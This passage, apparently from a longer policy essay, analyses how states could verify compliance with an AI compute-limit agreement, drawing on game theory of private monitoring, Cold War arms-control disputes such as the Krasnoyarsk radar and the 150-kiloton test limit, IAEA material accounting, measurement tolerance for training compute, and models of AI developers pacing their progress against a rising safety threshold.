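The problem is mildest when the two sides' signals nearly always agree, for example when two governments read the same sensor over separate and occasionally faulty links. A state that sees an alarm can then be almost certain that its rival saw it too, so its best choice is to join the punishment. Mailath and Morris (2006, *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*) proved that an agreement designed for fully shared signals survives small disagreements if each player strictly prefers to follow it and behaviour depends only on a fixed number of recent signals.

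Permanent retaliation fails the second condition, because a single alarm affects play forever. In Mailath and Morris's example, a player sees an alarm and starts racing, almost sure that the other player will too. A long run of good signals follows. If good signals are more common when one side races than when both do, each one suggests that the other player missed the alarm and is still cooperating. Eventually the first player is so confident of this that racing is no longer its best choice, so the threat is no longer credible. Two governments could avoid this with a rule such as racing only if either of the last two inspection reports contained an alarm. Such rules may limit how much the states can gain from cooperating. Mailath and Morris do not know how much in general, but they cite work on some prisoner's dilemmas where the loss is dramatic.

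If the two sides' evidence is unrelated, they need a different method. *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ely and Välimäki, 1999) showed that patient players can sustain cooperation if their private monitoring is accurate enough. *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) studied the general class of strategies that remain a player's best choice whatever the other player has seen.

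Generous tit-for-tat is a strategy of this kind if states forgive the largest share of alarms that still deters racing, about 18% in the running example. A state is then indifferent between racing and restraint in every period, whatever it believes about the rival's evidence. It therefore has no reason to skip retaliation after an alarm or to race without one.

This balance is easy to upset. A state gains by cheating if the actual detection rate is 0.4, and does best to ignore all its alarms if the rate is 0.6. Even at exactly 0.5, a state that raced in every period would average the same payoff as an honest one, 0.94, while its victim would average about -0.31. Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, proved that all such arrangements in the prisoner's dilemma share this weakness. Players who race whenever doing so doesn't lower their payoff do better than those who follow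 the strategy, and once these players have spread, players who always race can displace them. Ely and colleagues also found that their method cannot support the full range of cooperative outcomes in most games other than the prisoner's dilemma.

Players can also tell each other what they have seen. Matsushima and Kandori (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, considered firms that each see only their own sales. After a bad month, one firm may suspect secret price cuts while its competitors suspect nothing. If the firms announce their observations, the announcements are public information, and the firms can base punishments on them.

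The announcements have to be honest, but a player will not want to report evidence that triggers a sanction on itself as well, as Compte (1998) pointed out in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*. With three or more players, the group may be able to detect cheating without everyone's report. Two players cannot do this, but Compte showed that they can almost always get close to the best joint outcome. Revealing observations after a delay also reduces the waste from false alarms. Heller notes that these schemes leave players indifferent between telling the truth and lying, so players have no positive reason to be honest.

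Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, model players whose reports can be checked against each other. The players' signals are noisy, but they are closely correlated while everyone cooperates and less correlated after someone cheats. A cheat cannot predict the other player's report, so a false report is likely to clash with it. Under these conditions, players can come close to full cooperation even though their signals would be too poor to support it without communication. Washington and Beijing could try something similar at a declared data centre by taking separate readings and comparing them.

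The most general result does not require players to communicate except through their actions. Sugaya (2011), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. This holds under almost any form of private monitoring, if each player's signals take enough different values. Sugaya (2022), the published version, covers two players. The players divide the game into long review phases and use their actions to send each other messages, so two states would have to communicate by racing in some periods and holding back in others. When each player has two choices, the 2011 proof requires at least six possible signals per player, but a simple alarm has only two. Governments that acted every six months might need decades to complete one phase. The theorem shows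 that cooperation is possible with private evidence, but it doesn't provide terms that negotiators could put in a treaty.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

The United States and the Soviet Union tried communication under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted their defences against nuclear missiles. The treaty provided for a Standing Consultative Commission, where each side could raise doubts about the other's compliance, volunteer information and discuss ambiguous events. The commission met privately in Geneva, had no inspectors and could not rule on disputes.

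*A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (Podvig, 2000) describes the Soviet Union as generally on the defensive in the treaty's first fifteen years. The United States repeatedly questioned Soviet compliance, but most of the questions concerned ambiguous parts of the text. The two governments settled many of them with agreed statements, such as one on what counted as testing equipment "in ABM mode". Each statement gave them a more precise rule for recognising a violation, which made later alarms more informative.

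This worked less well in the early 1980s. According to Everard's *Arms Control Discourse*, the Reagan administration gave the commission a much smaller role in its first term, and public accusations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion there harder.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983, American intelligence detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty allowed new radars for early warning of missile attack only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, because large inland radars could form the basis of a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast across the Soviet Union.

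*Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) draws on a leaked secret report describing the argument in the commission. The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, asked the Soviet side to stop building the radar until the two sides had resolved the matter. Viktor Starodubov, the Soviet commissioner, called the charge "groundless" and said that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. Ellis replied that a radar in that position could not follow the launches or landings of Soviet crewed spacecraft, and that it resembled other Soviet radars that Moscow had identified as early-warning stations.

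Both governments could see the Krasnoyarsk radar, so they disagreed only about its purpose, which Moscow knew and Washington had to infer. In December 1986 a Soviet official, Vitaly Katayev, acknowledged in an internal note that the radar contradicted the ABM Treaty. Zaikov, Chebrikov and colleagues (1987), in *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, advised the Soviet leadership on how to bargain over the radar, but did not argue that it was lawful. The signatories, who included the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accused the United States of breaking the same article with radars in Greenland and Britain, which Washington described as upgrades of existing stations. They suggested freezing work at Krasnoyarsk if the Americans froze work in Britain. As a last resort, Moscow could dismantle the equipment if both sides promised not to leave the treaty for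 ten years.

By then the Soviet Union had begun to open the site. In September 1987 it let three members of the US Congress tour the radar, on a trip that grew out of contacts between Soviet scientists and an American environmental group. In October it announced that work had stopped, and in December it invited American inspectors to photograph two other disputed radars. The United States still wanted the Krasnoyarsk radar demolished. When a review of the treaty ended in 1988, it declared new nuclear arms agreements "impossible" until the radar was demolished, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Shevardnadze then proposed that experts list which parts of the site were incompatible with the treaty, Nitze and Timbie told the US secretary of state in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*.

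In September 1989 Shevardnadze told the new secretary of state, James Baker, that the radar was for early warning and that the Soviet Union had put it inland for convenience and to save money, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019). A month later he told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation". He said the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters with this station", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

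In the communication models, players are honest because lying gains them nothing. In the commission, Moscow lost little by denying the violation, while confessing would have embarrassed it and obliged it to demolish an expensive radar. Moscow had more to lose by denial once Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a treaty reducing long-range nuclear weapons and the radar stood in the way. Washington then had a sanction that mattered to Moscow and could apply it without abandoning the ABM Treaty.

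### Why accusers withhold or inflate evidence

Evidence can reveal how a state obtained it. Washington could discuss the Krasnoyarsk radar fairly freely, because both sides knew about reconnaissance satellites and the treaty protected their use. Disclosing an intercepted message or the account of an employee at an AI laboratory would be much harder. If only a dozen people knew about a secret project, a convincing accusation might reveal who talked. The accuser would then lose the source just when it needed to learn how the rival responded.

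A state may also stay quiet because it wants the agreement to survive. A public charge creates pressure to respond, and the response may hurt the accuser too, which is Compte's point about reporting. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* reported in 1980 that the United States had privately protested to Moscow over a suspected breach of the limit on underground nuclear tests. In *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*, Powell told Reagan in 1988 that the president's advisers were divided over whether to call the radar a "material breach", which would have given the United States legal grounds to leave the treaty.

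Other officials have reason to exaggerate. The Reagan administration wanted to develop the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile-defence programme that the ABM Treaty constrained, and Soviet violations helped its case. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* (1989) observed that Shevardnadze's admission took that argument away. In March 1985, American officials described the radar as able to direct interceptors and run missile defences for much of Soviet Asia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. But instructions to American negotiators in 1988, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, stated that the physical features visible by satellite could not reliably distinguish a missile-defence radar from an early-warning one.

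Honest analysts could have made the same mistake. Gertz reports that the secret assessment ruled out early warning as the radar's purpose, partly because a radar on the northeastern border would have given six more minutes' notice of an attack. If Shevardnadze was telling the truth in 1989, the Soviet Union had accepted the shorter notice to save money. Washington probably misjudged the motive, though it was right about the violation. The Federation of American Scientists, which favoured keeping the treaty, was more cautious in 1984. It described the dispute as concerning "a single enormous and vulnerable radar of disputable purpose", and argued that abandoning the treaty would do far more harm than the alleged violations.

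Withholding evidence and exaggerating it do different damage. The table assumes that the two states in the running example treat public accusations as their shared alarm. It compares a government that reports every alarm, one that withholds 40% of them, and one that reports them all but also makes a baseless accusation in 10% of the periods without an alarm. The last column gives the highest payoff the states could sustain under the formula for shared alarms, where mutual restraint is worth 1.

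| Accuser's habit | Chance of accusation after a violation | Chance after compliance | Likelihood ratio | Best attainable value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports every alarm | 50% | 5% | 10 | 0.94 |
| Withholds 40% of alarms | 30% | 3% | 10 | 0.94 |
| Adds baseless accusations | 55% | 14.5% | 3.8 | 0.82 |

If a government withholds true and false alarms equally often, accusations become rarer but no less reliable, and the states can compensate with a longer punishment. Baseless accusations make every accusation less informative, which a longer punishment cannot fix. But the best evidence often comes from the sources that agencies most want to protect. If governments published only their weaker evidence, withholding would also lower the likelihood ratio of accusations.

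### Shared data and a neutral verifier

If both governments received the same inspection data from declared AI sites, they could follow a common rule for punishment, and neither would mistake the other's response for an unprovoked violation. The main benefit would be a larger margin for error in estimating the detection rate. Racing for two periods after a shared alarm deters cheating at any detection rate above about 0.37, whereas finely tuned retaliation based on private evidence works only if the states know the rate exactly.

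Shared data alone would not have settled the Krasnoyarsk dispute, because the treaty restricted early-warning radars but permitted radars for tracking objects in space. Moscow could answer any photograph by saying the radar was for space tracking. An AI agreement that banned only certain uses of large computing clusters would allow the same defence. Compulsory registration of large clusters would rule it out, since an unregistered cluster would be a violation whatever its owner said it was for.

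Inspectors would also need a right to visit suspicious sites quickly. Four years passed between the radar's discovery and the congressional visit, and a State Department spokesman said such tours were "no substitute for effective verification" (Los Angeles Times, 1987).

A neutral verifier could help when a state has evidence it cannot publish. Washington could pass a tip to the verifier in confidence, and the verifier could inspect the site and give both governments the same findings. Washington would not have to reveal its source, although the choice of site might give Beijing a clue. Washington also could not exaggerate what the inspectors found. To discourage baseless tips, the agreement could limit each state to a few inspection requests a year, so that using one on a weak suspicion would leave fewer for stronger ones.

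A rival would still demand to see the verifier's evidence. In 2008 the International Atomic Energy Agency was questioning Iran about documents from member states that suggested past work on a nuclear warhead. Those states had not authorised the agency to give Iran copies of much of the material, and Iran dismissed the documents as forgeries. Inspectors can avoid this problem if they can collect their own evidence at the site.

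Both states would also have to trust the monitoring devices. Shih and colleagues discuss how the United States and China could do verification research that both sides trust. If engineers from both countries had designed and tested a device together, China could not easily dismiss its alarms as American fabrications, and the United States would have less reason to suspect that the device had missed something.

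## Measurement error and permitted slack in compute limits

Two governments that receive the same inspection data still have to decide which readings count as violations. Inspectors would estimate the size of a training run from the number of chips, the running time and how busy the chips were, and each of these figures is uncertain. If readings are as likely to be too high as too low, a government that used exactly the permitted amount of compute would appear to exceed the limit half the time. Agreements can allow for this with a tolerance band, a margin above the limit within which a reading does not count as a violation.

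### Setting the trigger

Suppose the cap is 100 units of computation and readings are normally distributed around the true figure, with a standard deviation of 15 units. The states treat only readings above 125 as alarms. This trigger is 25/15, or about 1.67, standard deviations above the cap, so a state that used exactly 100 units would set off a false alarm in 4.8% of periods. A state that used 125 units would set off an alarm half the time, because its readings would be as likely to fall below the trigger as above it. These are almost exactly the error rates of the running example.

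The detection rate now depends on the size of the violation, however. For a state that exceeds the cap by x percent, it is:

d(x) = 1 - Φ((25 - x)/15)

Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable is less than z standard deviations above its mean. Suppose also that the gain from cheating is proportional to the overshoot, at 0.02 per percentage point, so a 25% overshoot brings the full gain of 0.5. Two periods of racing after an alarm reduce a state's payoff by about 1.58. The expected loss from cheating is this reduction multiplied by the amount that cheating raises the probability of an alarm.

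| Overshoot | Gain | Chance of an alarm | Expected loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 4.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 7% | 0.14 | 11.5% | 0.11 | +0.03 |
| 13% | 0.26 | 21% | 0.26 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.71 | -0.21 |
| 100% | 2.00 | nearly 100% | 1.51 | +0.49 |

Two periods of racing deter a 25% overshoot but not a small one. Any overshoot below about 13% is profitable, and the most profitable is about 7%. This is due to the shape of the normal curve. Going from 0% to 1% over the cap raises the chance of an alarm by only 0.7 percentage points, while going from 24% to 25% raises it by 2.7, and the state gains the same 0.02 from each step. A profit of 0.03 is small, but a state could make it in every period, and the gains may accumulate.

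A longer punishment removes the profit, at a price.

| Periods of racing | Most profitable small overshoot | Average value if both comply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 3% | 0.90 |
| 4 | 1% | 0.87 |
| 5 | None | 0.85 |

These figures include readings of only one state. If inspectors measured both states in the same way, false alarms would occur in about 9% of periods and the value would be even lower.

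The states could move the trigger instead. With a trigger 30% above the cap, false alarms fall to 2.3% of periods, but it then takes twelve periods of racing, or six years, to make small overshoots unprofitable, and the states keep 0.87. Better measurement helps much more. If inspectors halved the standard deviation to 7.5% and the states set the trigger 12.5% above the cap, two periods of racing would deter small overshoots completely, and the states would keep 0.92.

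Very large overshoots can be profitable even though they are almost certain to set off an alarm. A state that uses twice its allowance gains 2 and loses 1.58 from the punishment. If the punishment is two periods of racing, any overshoot above about 75% is profitable. That threshold rises to about 150% with five periods and about 300% with permanent racing. If the gain keeps growing in proportion to the overshoot, a large enough violation will be profitable under any finite punishment, however reliably inspectors detect it. To prevent such a violation, inspectors would have to stop the run while it was under way.

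### What an overshoot is worth

Capability probably doesn't grow in proportion to training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale and found that capability rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute, so each doubling of compute adds about the same amount. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year on this scale, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On these figures, a training run 25% over the cap would add about 0.04 units, or less than four weeks of progress at that rate.

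The assumed gain of 0.5 from a 25% overshoot therefore looks much too high. If the gain instead rises with the logarithm of compute, and a state has to use ten times its allowance to gain 0.5, a single period of racing would deter every overshoot up to about 44 times the cap, and the states would keep 0.96. Small breaches at declared sites would then hardly matter, unless a slightly larger model crossed an important threshold.

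### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 banned American and Soviet underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. Bomb designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so a state could break the limit by accident. The Nuclear Museum gives the example of a device that its designers expect to yield 145 kilotons but that proves more powerful.

The Soviet side raised this problem during the negotiations. FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* reproduces the understanding that followed. Under it, one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations. The understanding did not define "slight", but it let either side ask for consultations about such breaches. The United States added that it would review each breach to make sure it was not part of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

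Counting breaches over a year can be a good way to catch small overshoots. Suppose a state carries out ten declared training runs a year, each with the error rates of the example above, and is penalised only if it has more than two alarms. An honest state would be penalised in about 1% of years, while a state that overshot by 7% on every run would be penalised in 9.8%. The rule is almost ten times as likely to penalise the overshooting state as the honest one, whereas a single reading is only 2.4 times as likely to give an alarm for the overshooting state. However, a state could deliberately use its two permitted breaches on runs it cared about.

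This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they were not independent in the test ban. The United States estimated Soviet yields mainly from the strength of distant seismic signals. In the 1980s American officials put the uncertainty at about a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton test might be estimated at anything from 75 to 300 kilotons. If 95% of estimates fell in that range, keeping false alarms to 5% for tests exactly at the limit would have meant ignoring any estimate below about 270 kilotons. Seismologists thought that calibrating the method to the Soviet test site could reduce the uncertainty to a factor of 1.3, which would have lowered the cutoff to about 190 kilotons.

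Differences in the rock under the test sites also caused systematic errors. An explosion of a given yield sends a stronger seismic signal from the main Soviet site than from the American one in Nevada. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) argued that failing to allow for this difference had led to overestimates of Soviet yields and false accusations of cheating. Taking more readings does not correct such an error, because all of them are biased upward.

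The Reagan administration nevertheless judged that several Soviet tests had probably exceeded the limit. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* went further, arguing that the Soviet Union nearly doubled the size of its tests soon after the United States halved its estimates of Soviet yields. If so, Moscow was probing how much Washington would tolerate, but the evidence was the same disputed yield estimates. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, considered the whole series of tests and reported that statistical studies had found them consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

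The dispute delayed ratification until both sides agreed on better measurements. A 1990 protocol let each side send inspectors to the other's site for tests with a planned yield above 35 kilotons, and measure the shock wave in nearby rock for those above 50 kilotons. Monitoring therefore began at less than a quarter of the legal limit, so a state that slightly understated its planned yield could not reach the limit unobserved. The treaty came into force that December, sixteen years after the two governments signed it.

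### Plutonium that goes missing on paper

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes a similar calculation when it checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. At a plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder, inspectors take the opening stock, add what came in, and subtract what went out and what remains. They call the difference "material unaccounted for". It is almost never zero because every measurement contains error, so inspectors compare it with the standard deviation expected from those errors. Setting the alarm threshold about 1.65 standard deviations above zero gives a false alarm rate of 5%.

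The IAEA's standard assumption for a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel is a measurement error of about 1% of the plutonium processed. A large plant might process 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, which gives a standard deviation of 80 kilograms. An alarm threshold of about 130 kilograms then gives a 5% chance of a false alarm. The agency treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. A state that removed that much over a year would raise the chance of an alarm only to about 6%. It would have to remove about 260 kilograms, enough for more than thirty bombs, before the chance reached 95%.

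Accounting alone therefore cannot protect a large plant, so the agency also uses cameras, seals and more frequent stocktaking. AI inspectors would have an easier task in one respect, because a training run 7% over the limit produces a model barely better than a legal one, whereas the 8 kilograms that measurement error can hide are enough for a weapon.

### How accurately a company can count

European law already relies on estimates of training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) lets developers choose their own method of estimation, provided they document their assumptions and believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report.

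A company that honestly reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP might have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25 and still have met the accuracy requirement, though the margin doesn't entitle anyone to exceed the threshold by 30%. If 95% of such estimates fell within 30% of the true value, their standard deviation would be about 15%, the figure in the worked example.

One of the Commission's two methods for estimating training compute multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the average utilisation (the share of peak speed that the chips achieve). Utilisation is often the least certain of these. The Commission estimates that a model trained with 370,000 H100 chip-hours took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming 50% utilisation. At 40%, the figure would be a fifth lower. Inspectors could remove much of this uncertainty if they could read the chips' logs.

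States would still need to agree on what to count. Under the Commission's rules, a developer who generates 100 private samples of synthetic training data and keeps ten must count the computation for all 100. The developer need not count the computation used for exploratory research that leads to more efficient training methods, or for training a larger model whose outputs are used to train the new one. In a treaty, those exclusions would let a state use unlimited computation to find a better method and then apply it in a run just below the cap.

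A more demanding proposal is to account for all of a company's computing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to publish, perhaps every two weeks, how much of their computing they use to make models more capable, with an estimated error rate and an outside audit. They consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to misreport. With extra auditing measures, they think the error could be kept to about 6%. If that were the standard deviation, a trigger 10% above the cap would give the same 4.8% false alarm rate, and responding with two periods of racing would deter small overshoots. Nobody has yet tested the 6% figure on a company or state that was trying to cheat.

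### Why a fixed cap loosens

Draft treaties set their limits in FLOP because inspectors can count chips and running time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2025, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. To pass off a banned run as one too small to need approval, a state would have to understate its compute at least a hundredfold, so an error of 15% or 30% would not be enough.

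The cap becomes less restrictive over time, because better algorithms and data let developers build a more capable model with the same computation. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a state that kept exactly to the cap would gain as much from six weeks of better algorithms as from a 25% overshoot. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and a run at the draft treaty's cap could match it after about nine months of progress at that rate. After two years, a run at the cap could match one that would have needed 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP at the start.

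Small clusters also become more important. The draft allows up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Running at 40% of their peak speed, these chips would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. After two years of sixfold annual improvement, the same capability would take 2.8 × 10^22 operations, which the chips could perform in 50 days.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold, mostly because it is hard to measure how much capability extra compute adds when the algorithms stay the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an earlier estimate of threefold a year. At that rate, a fixed cap would loosen ninefold in two years, compared with 36-fold at the sixfold rate.

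A low cap might also loosen more slowly than estimates from the largest models suggest. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test for this. A cap would probably also slow research, since researchers would have fewer large experiments to learn from. But AI systems are doing a growing share of the research, which could speed it up.

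Even so, estimates by Ho and colleagues suggest that a cap both sides obeyed perfectly would roughly halve the pace of AI progress. Capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year with training compute held constant, compared with 0.55 for the best models without a cap. The draft treaty would also restrict research to slow progress further, but research is much harder for rivals to monitor than computing.

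Recent American models show how much better algorithms can improve performance without exceeding a compute cap. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Proposals to cap training at 10^27 FLOP would not have affected any of those models.

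Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outsiders had assumed much larger training runs. Like American estimates of Soviet yields, their figures were consistently too high, which is another reason not to infer cheating from a model's strength.

The parties could lower the cap as algorithms improved. The draft treaty lets them modify its thresholds, but each revision would reopen a negotiation that either side could block. Fixing a schedule in advance would avoid this, but the parties would have to guess the rate of progress. If they assumed sixfold a year, then after two years the cap would be four times too strict if the true rate was threefold, and about eleven times too loose if it was twentyfold.

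### Limits that measure the model

A limit on what a model can do would not loosen in this way. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist proposed basing shared standards on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Better algorithms lower the loss just as more computation does, so a limit on loss would cover both. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models.

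Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the disclosure of OpenAI's figures but objected that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to Faisal, Kaplan's data show that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than all three and scored 137. A limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

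Rivals would also struggle to compare their readings. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per piece without making them any better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a limit on loss as part of a wider set of rules but think developers could game it. They point out that a company could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z, and that this model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was.

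The right margin would depend on how fast the loss was falling. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. A margin of 0.01 on the paper's scale equaled more than five months of progress at the old rate but only about three weeks at the new one. Negotiators who chose a margin in 2025 would have allowed far less extra time than they intended.

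The states could also use test scores to look for sudden accelerations. When Ho and colleagues tried this on simulated data, their method usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. If that were the false alarm rate for each six-month period, and the method caught every real violation, the best attainable value in the running example would be about 0.69. Ho and colleagues recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

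## How slow detection weakens restraint

Accurate evidence of cheating can still come too late to deter it. To separate delay from noise, suppose that in the running example each state always discovers a violation after a fixed delay and never sees a false alarm. A state that cheats until its rival finds out gets 1.5 in each period before discovery, and 0 in every later period if the rival responds with permanent racing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the state does better by cheating than by cooperating only if discovery takes more than ten periods, or five years. If the rival instead responds to the whole episode with just two periods of racing, the state does better by cheating once the delay exceeds three periods, or eighteen months.

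False alarms harm honest states however rare they are, but a delay in detection does them no harm while it stays below the critical length. Beyond that length, even the threat of permanent racing is too weak to sustain restraint.

These figures make slow detection look safer than it is, because a cheat in the running example keeps no lead once its rival responds.

### A safety threshold that keeps rising

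Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model a race in which a developer that cheats keeps its lead. Two AI developers each choose at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A developer's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold represents how much capability alignment research and institutions can cope with, and it rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

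No disaster can happen while the more capable developer is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a constant danger of one that would permanently end both developers' profits. A pause doesn't remove this danger until safety has caught up.

A developer's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at the lower rate β as its rival's capability grows. Fudenberg and Koh say the developers are "pacing" when both advance at speed g, exactly along the threshold. They write about companies but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

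If the hazard above the threshold is a constant h and the discount rate is r, a profit stream growing at rate g is worth 1/(r + h − g) times today's profit flow. This gives three values.

| Behaviour | Growth rate of profit | Present value |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | g(α - β) | 1/(r - g(α - β)) |
| Both race | α - β | 1/(r + h - (α - β)) |
| One races and its rival never notices | α - βg | 1/(r + h - (α - βg)) for the racer |

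If h is below (1 - g)(α - β), mutual racing is worth more to the developers than pacing. The threat of a race then deters nobody, so even instant detection cannot sustain pacing. The developers count only their own lost profits, so the race could still be terrible for everyone else.

If h lies between (1 - g)(α - β) and (1 - g)α, both developers prefer pacing to a mutual race, but each would do even better by racing while the other paced. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma. Pacing can last if each expects its rival to detect a departure and start racing soon enough.

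If h is above (1 - g)α, a developer would lose by racing even if its rival never found out, because the extra profit would not make up for the extra danger. Pacing then works at any detection lag because it needs no threats.

When developers can see each other's progress immediately, pacing and racing are both equilibria at intermediate risk, but mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium at high risk. If they see it only after a lag, mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every level of risk, though Fudenberg and Koh use a looser definition of equilibrium for that case. Quick detection therefore makes pacing possible, but developers still have to expect each other to pace.

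Restraint also depends on where the developers start. If one is ahead, the pacing strategy requires it to slow down and give up its lead while the other races to catch up. The leader may refuse if safety is too far behind. Even two equally capable developers may have raced too long for a pause to be worthwhile. With the numbers used below, they would rather keep racing than wait for safety to catch up once they had raced above the threshold for about a tenth of a unit of time.

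### The secret racer's head start

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that developers can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, after a lag L. A secret racer advances at speed 1 while its rival advances at speed g, so it is L(1 - g) ahead when the rival finds out. The rival punishes it by racing as well, but both are now moving at full speed, so the gap never closes.

Suppose that α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and h = 0.8. The two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so this is a case of intermediate risk. Pacing is worth 0.4, mutual racing 0.357, and racing without ever being noticed 0.435. A secret racer whose rival responds after a lag L gets a mixture of the last two:

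0.435 - 0.078 × e^(-2.3L)

This is more than 0.4 if L is greater than about 0.35, so pacing fails if the lag is longer than that. At that lag, the cheater would be about 0.17 units of capability ahead. Until a disaster ended both sides' profits, the cheater's would be 19% higher than if the two were level, and its rival's would be 29% lower.

The critical lag is very sensitive to the hazard.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing holds | Cheat's lead at that lag |
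|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing fails at any lag | – |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1 or more | No limit | – |

Two governments that both put the hazard at 0.9 could tolerate a lag nearly seven times as long as two that put it at 0.6. Evidence about the dangers of AI can therefore partly substitute for inspections. Faster safety research also helps. With a hazard of 0.8, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 would make pacing hold at any lag, while lowering it to 0.4 would reduce the critical lag from 0.35 to 0.15.

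The critical lag is 0.35 units of time, but the model does not fix the length of a unit. If the developers discounted the future as the states in the running example do, one unit would be about fourteen years and the critical lag about five years. But a developer that raced while its rival stood still would then increase its profit by only about 15% a year, which is far too slow for AI. If one unit were a year, the critical lag would be about four months. If everything in the model happens twice as fast, the critical lag halves.

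In this model, hidden AI systems bring no benefit and endanger nobody until their developers deploy them. In practice, a state could use a secret system immediately, for example to speed up research or find weaknesses in a rival's networks, which would make cheating more tempting and shorten the critical lag. It would also face the system's risks sooner, which would have the opposite effect. The time left for a useful response may also shrink during a long pause, as *Agreements Have a Clock* argues.

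Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies, such as METR, could shorten the detection lag by reporting on models before release. That would help, but METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that early evidence about research can be vague. Governments might learn of a possible violation months sooner but be much less sure that it was one.

### Slow news that a rival has stopped

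A lag can also delay the discovery of good behaviour. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers that are already racing, each of which can stop permanently. When one stops, the other finds out after a random delay. Disaster risk in the model comes from advancing the technology, so it ends once both have stopped. During the delay, the developer that stopped falls behind and remains exposed to the danger its rival creates.

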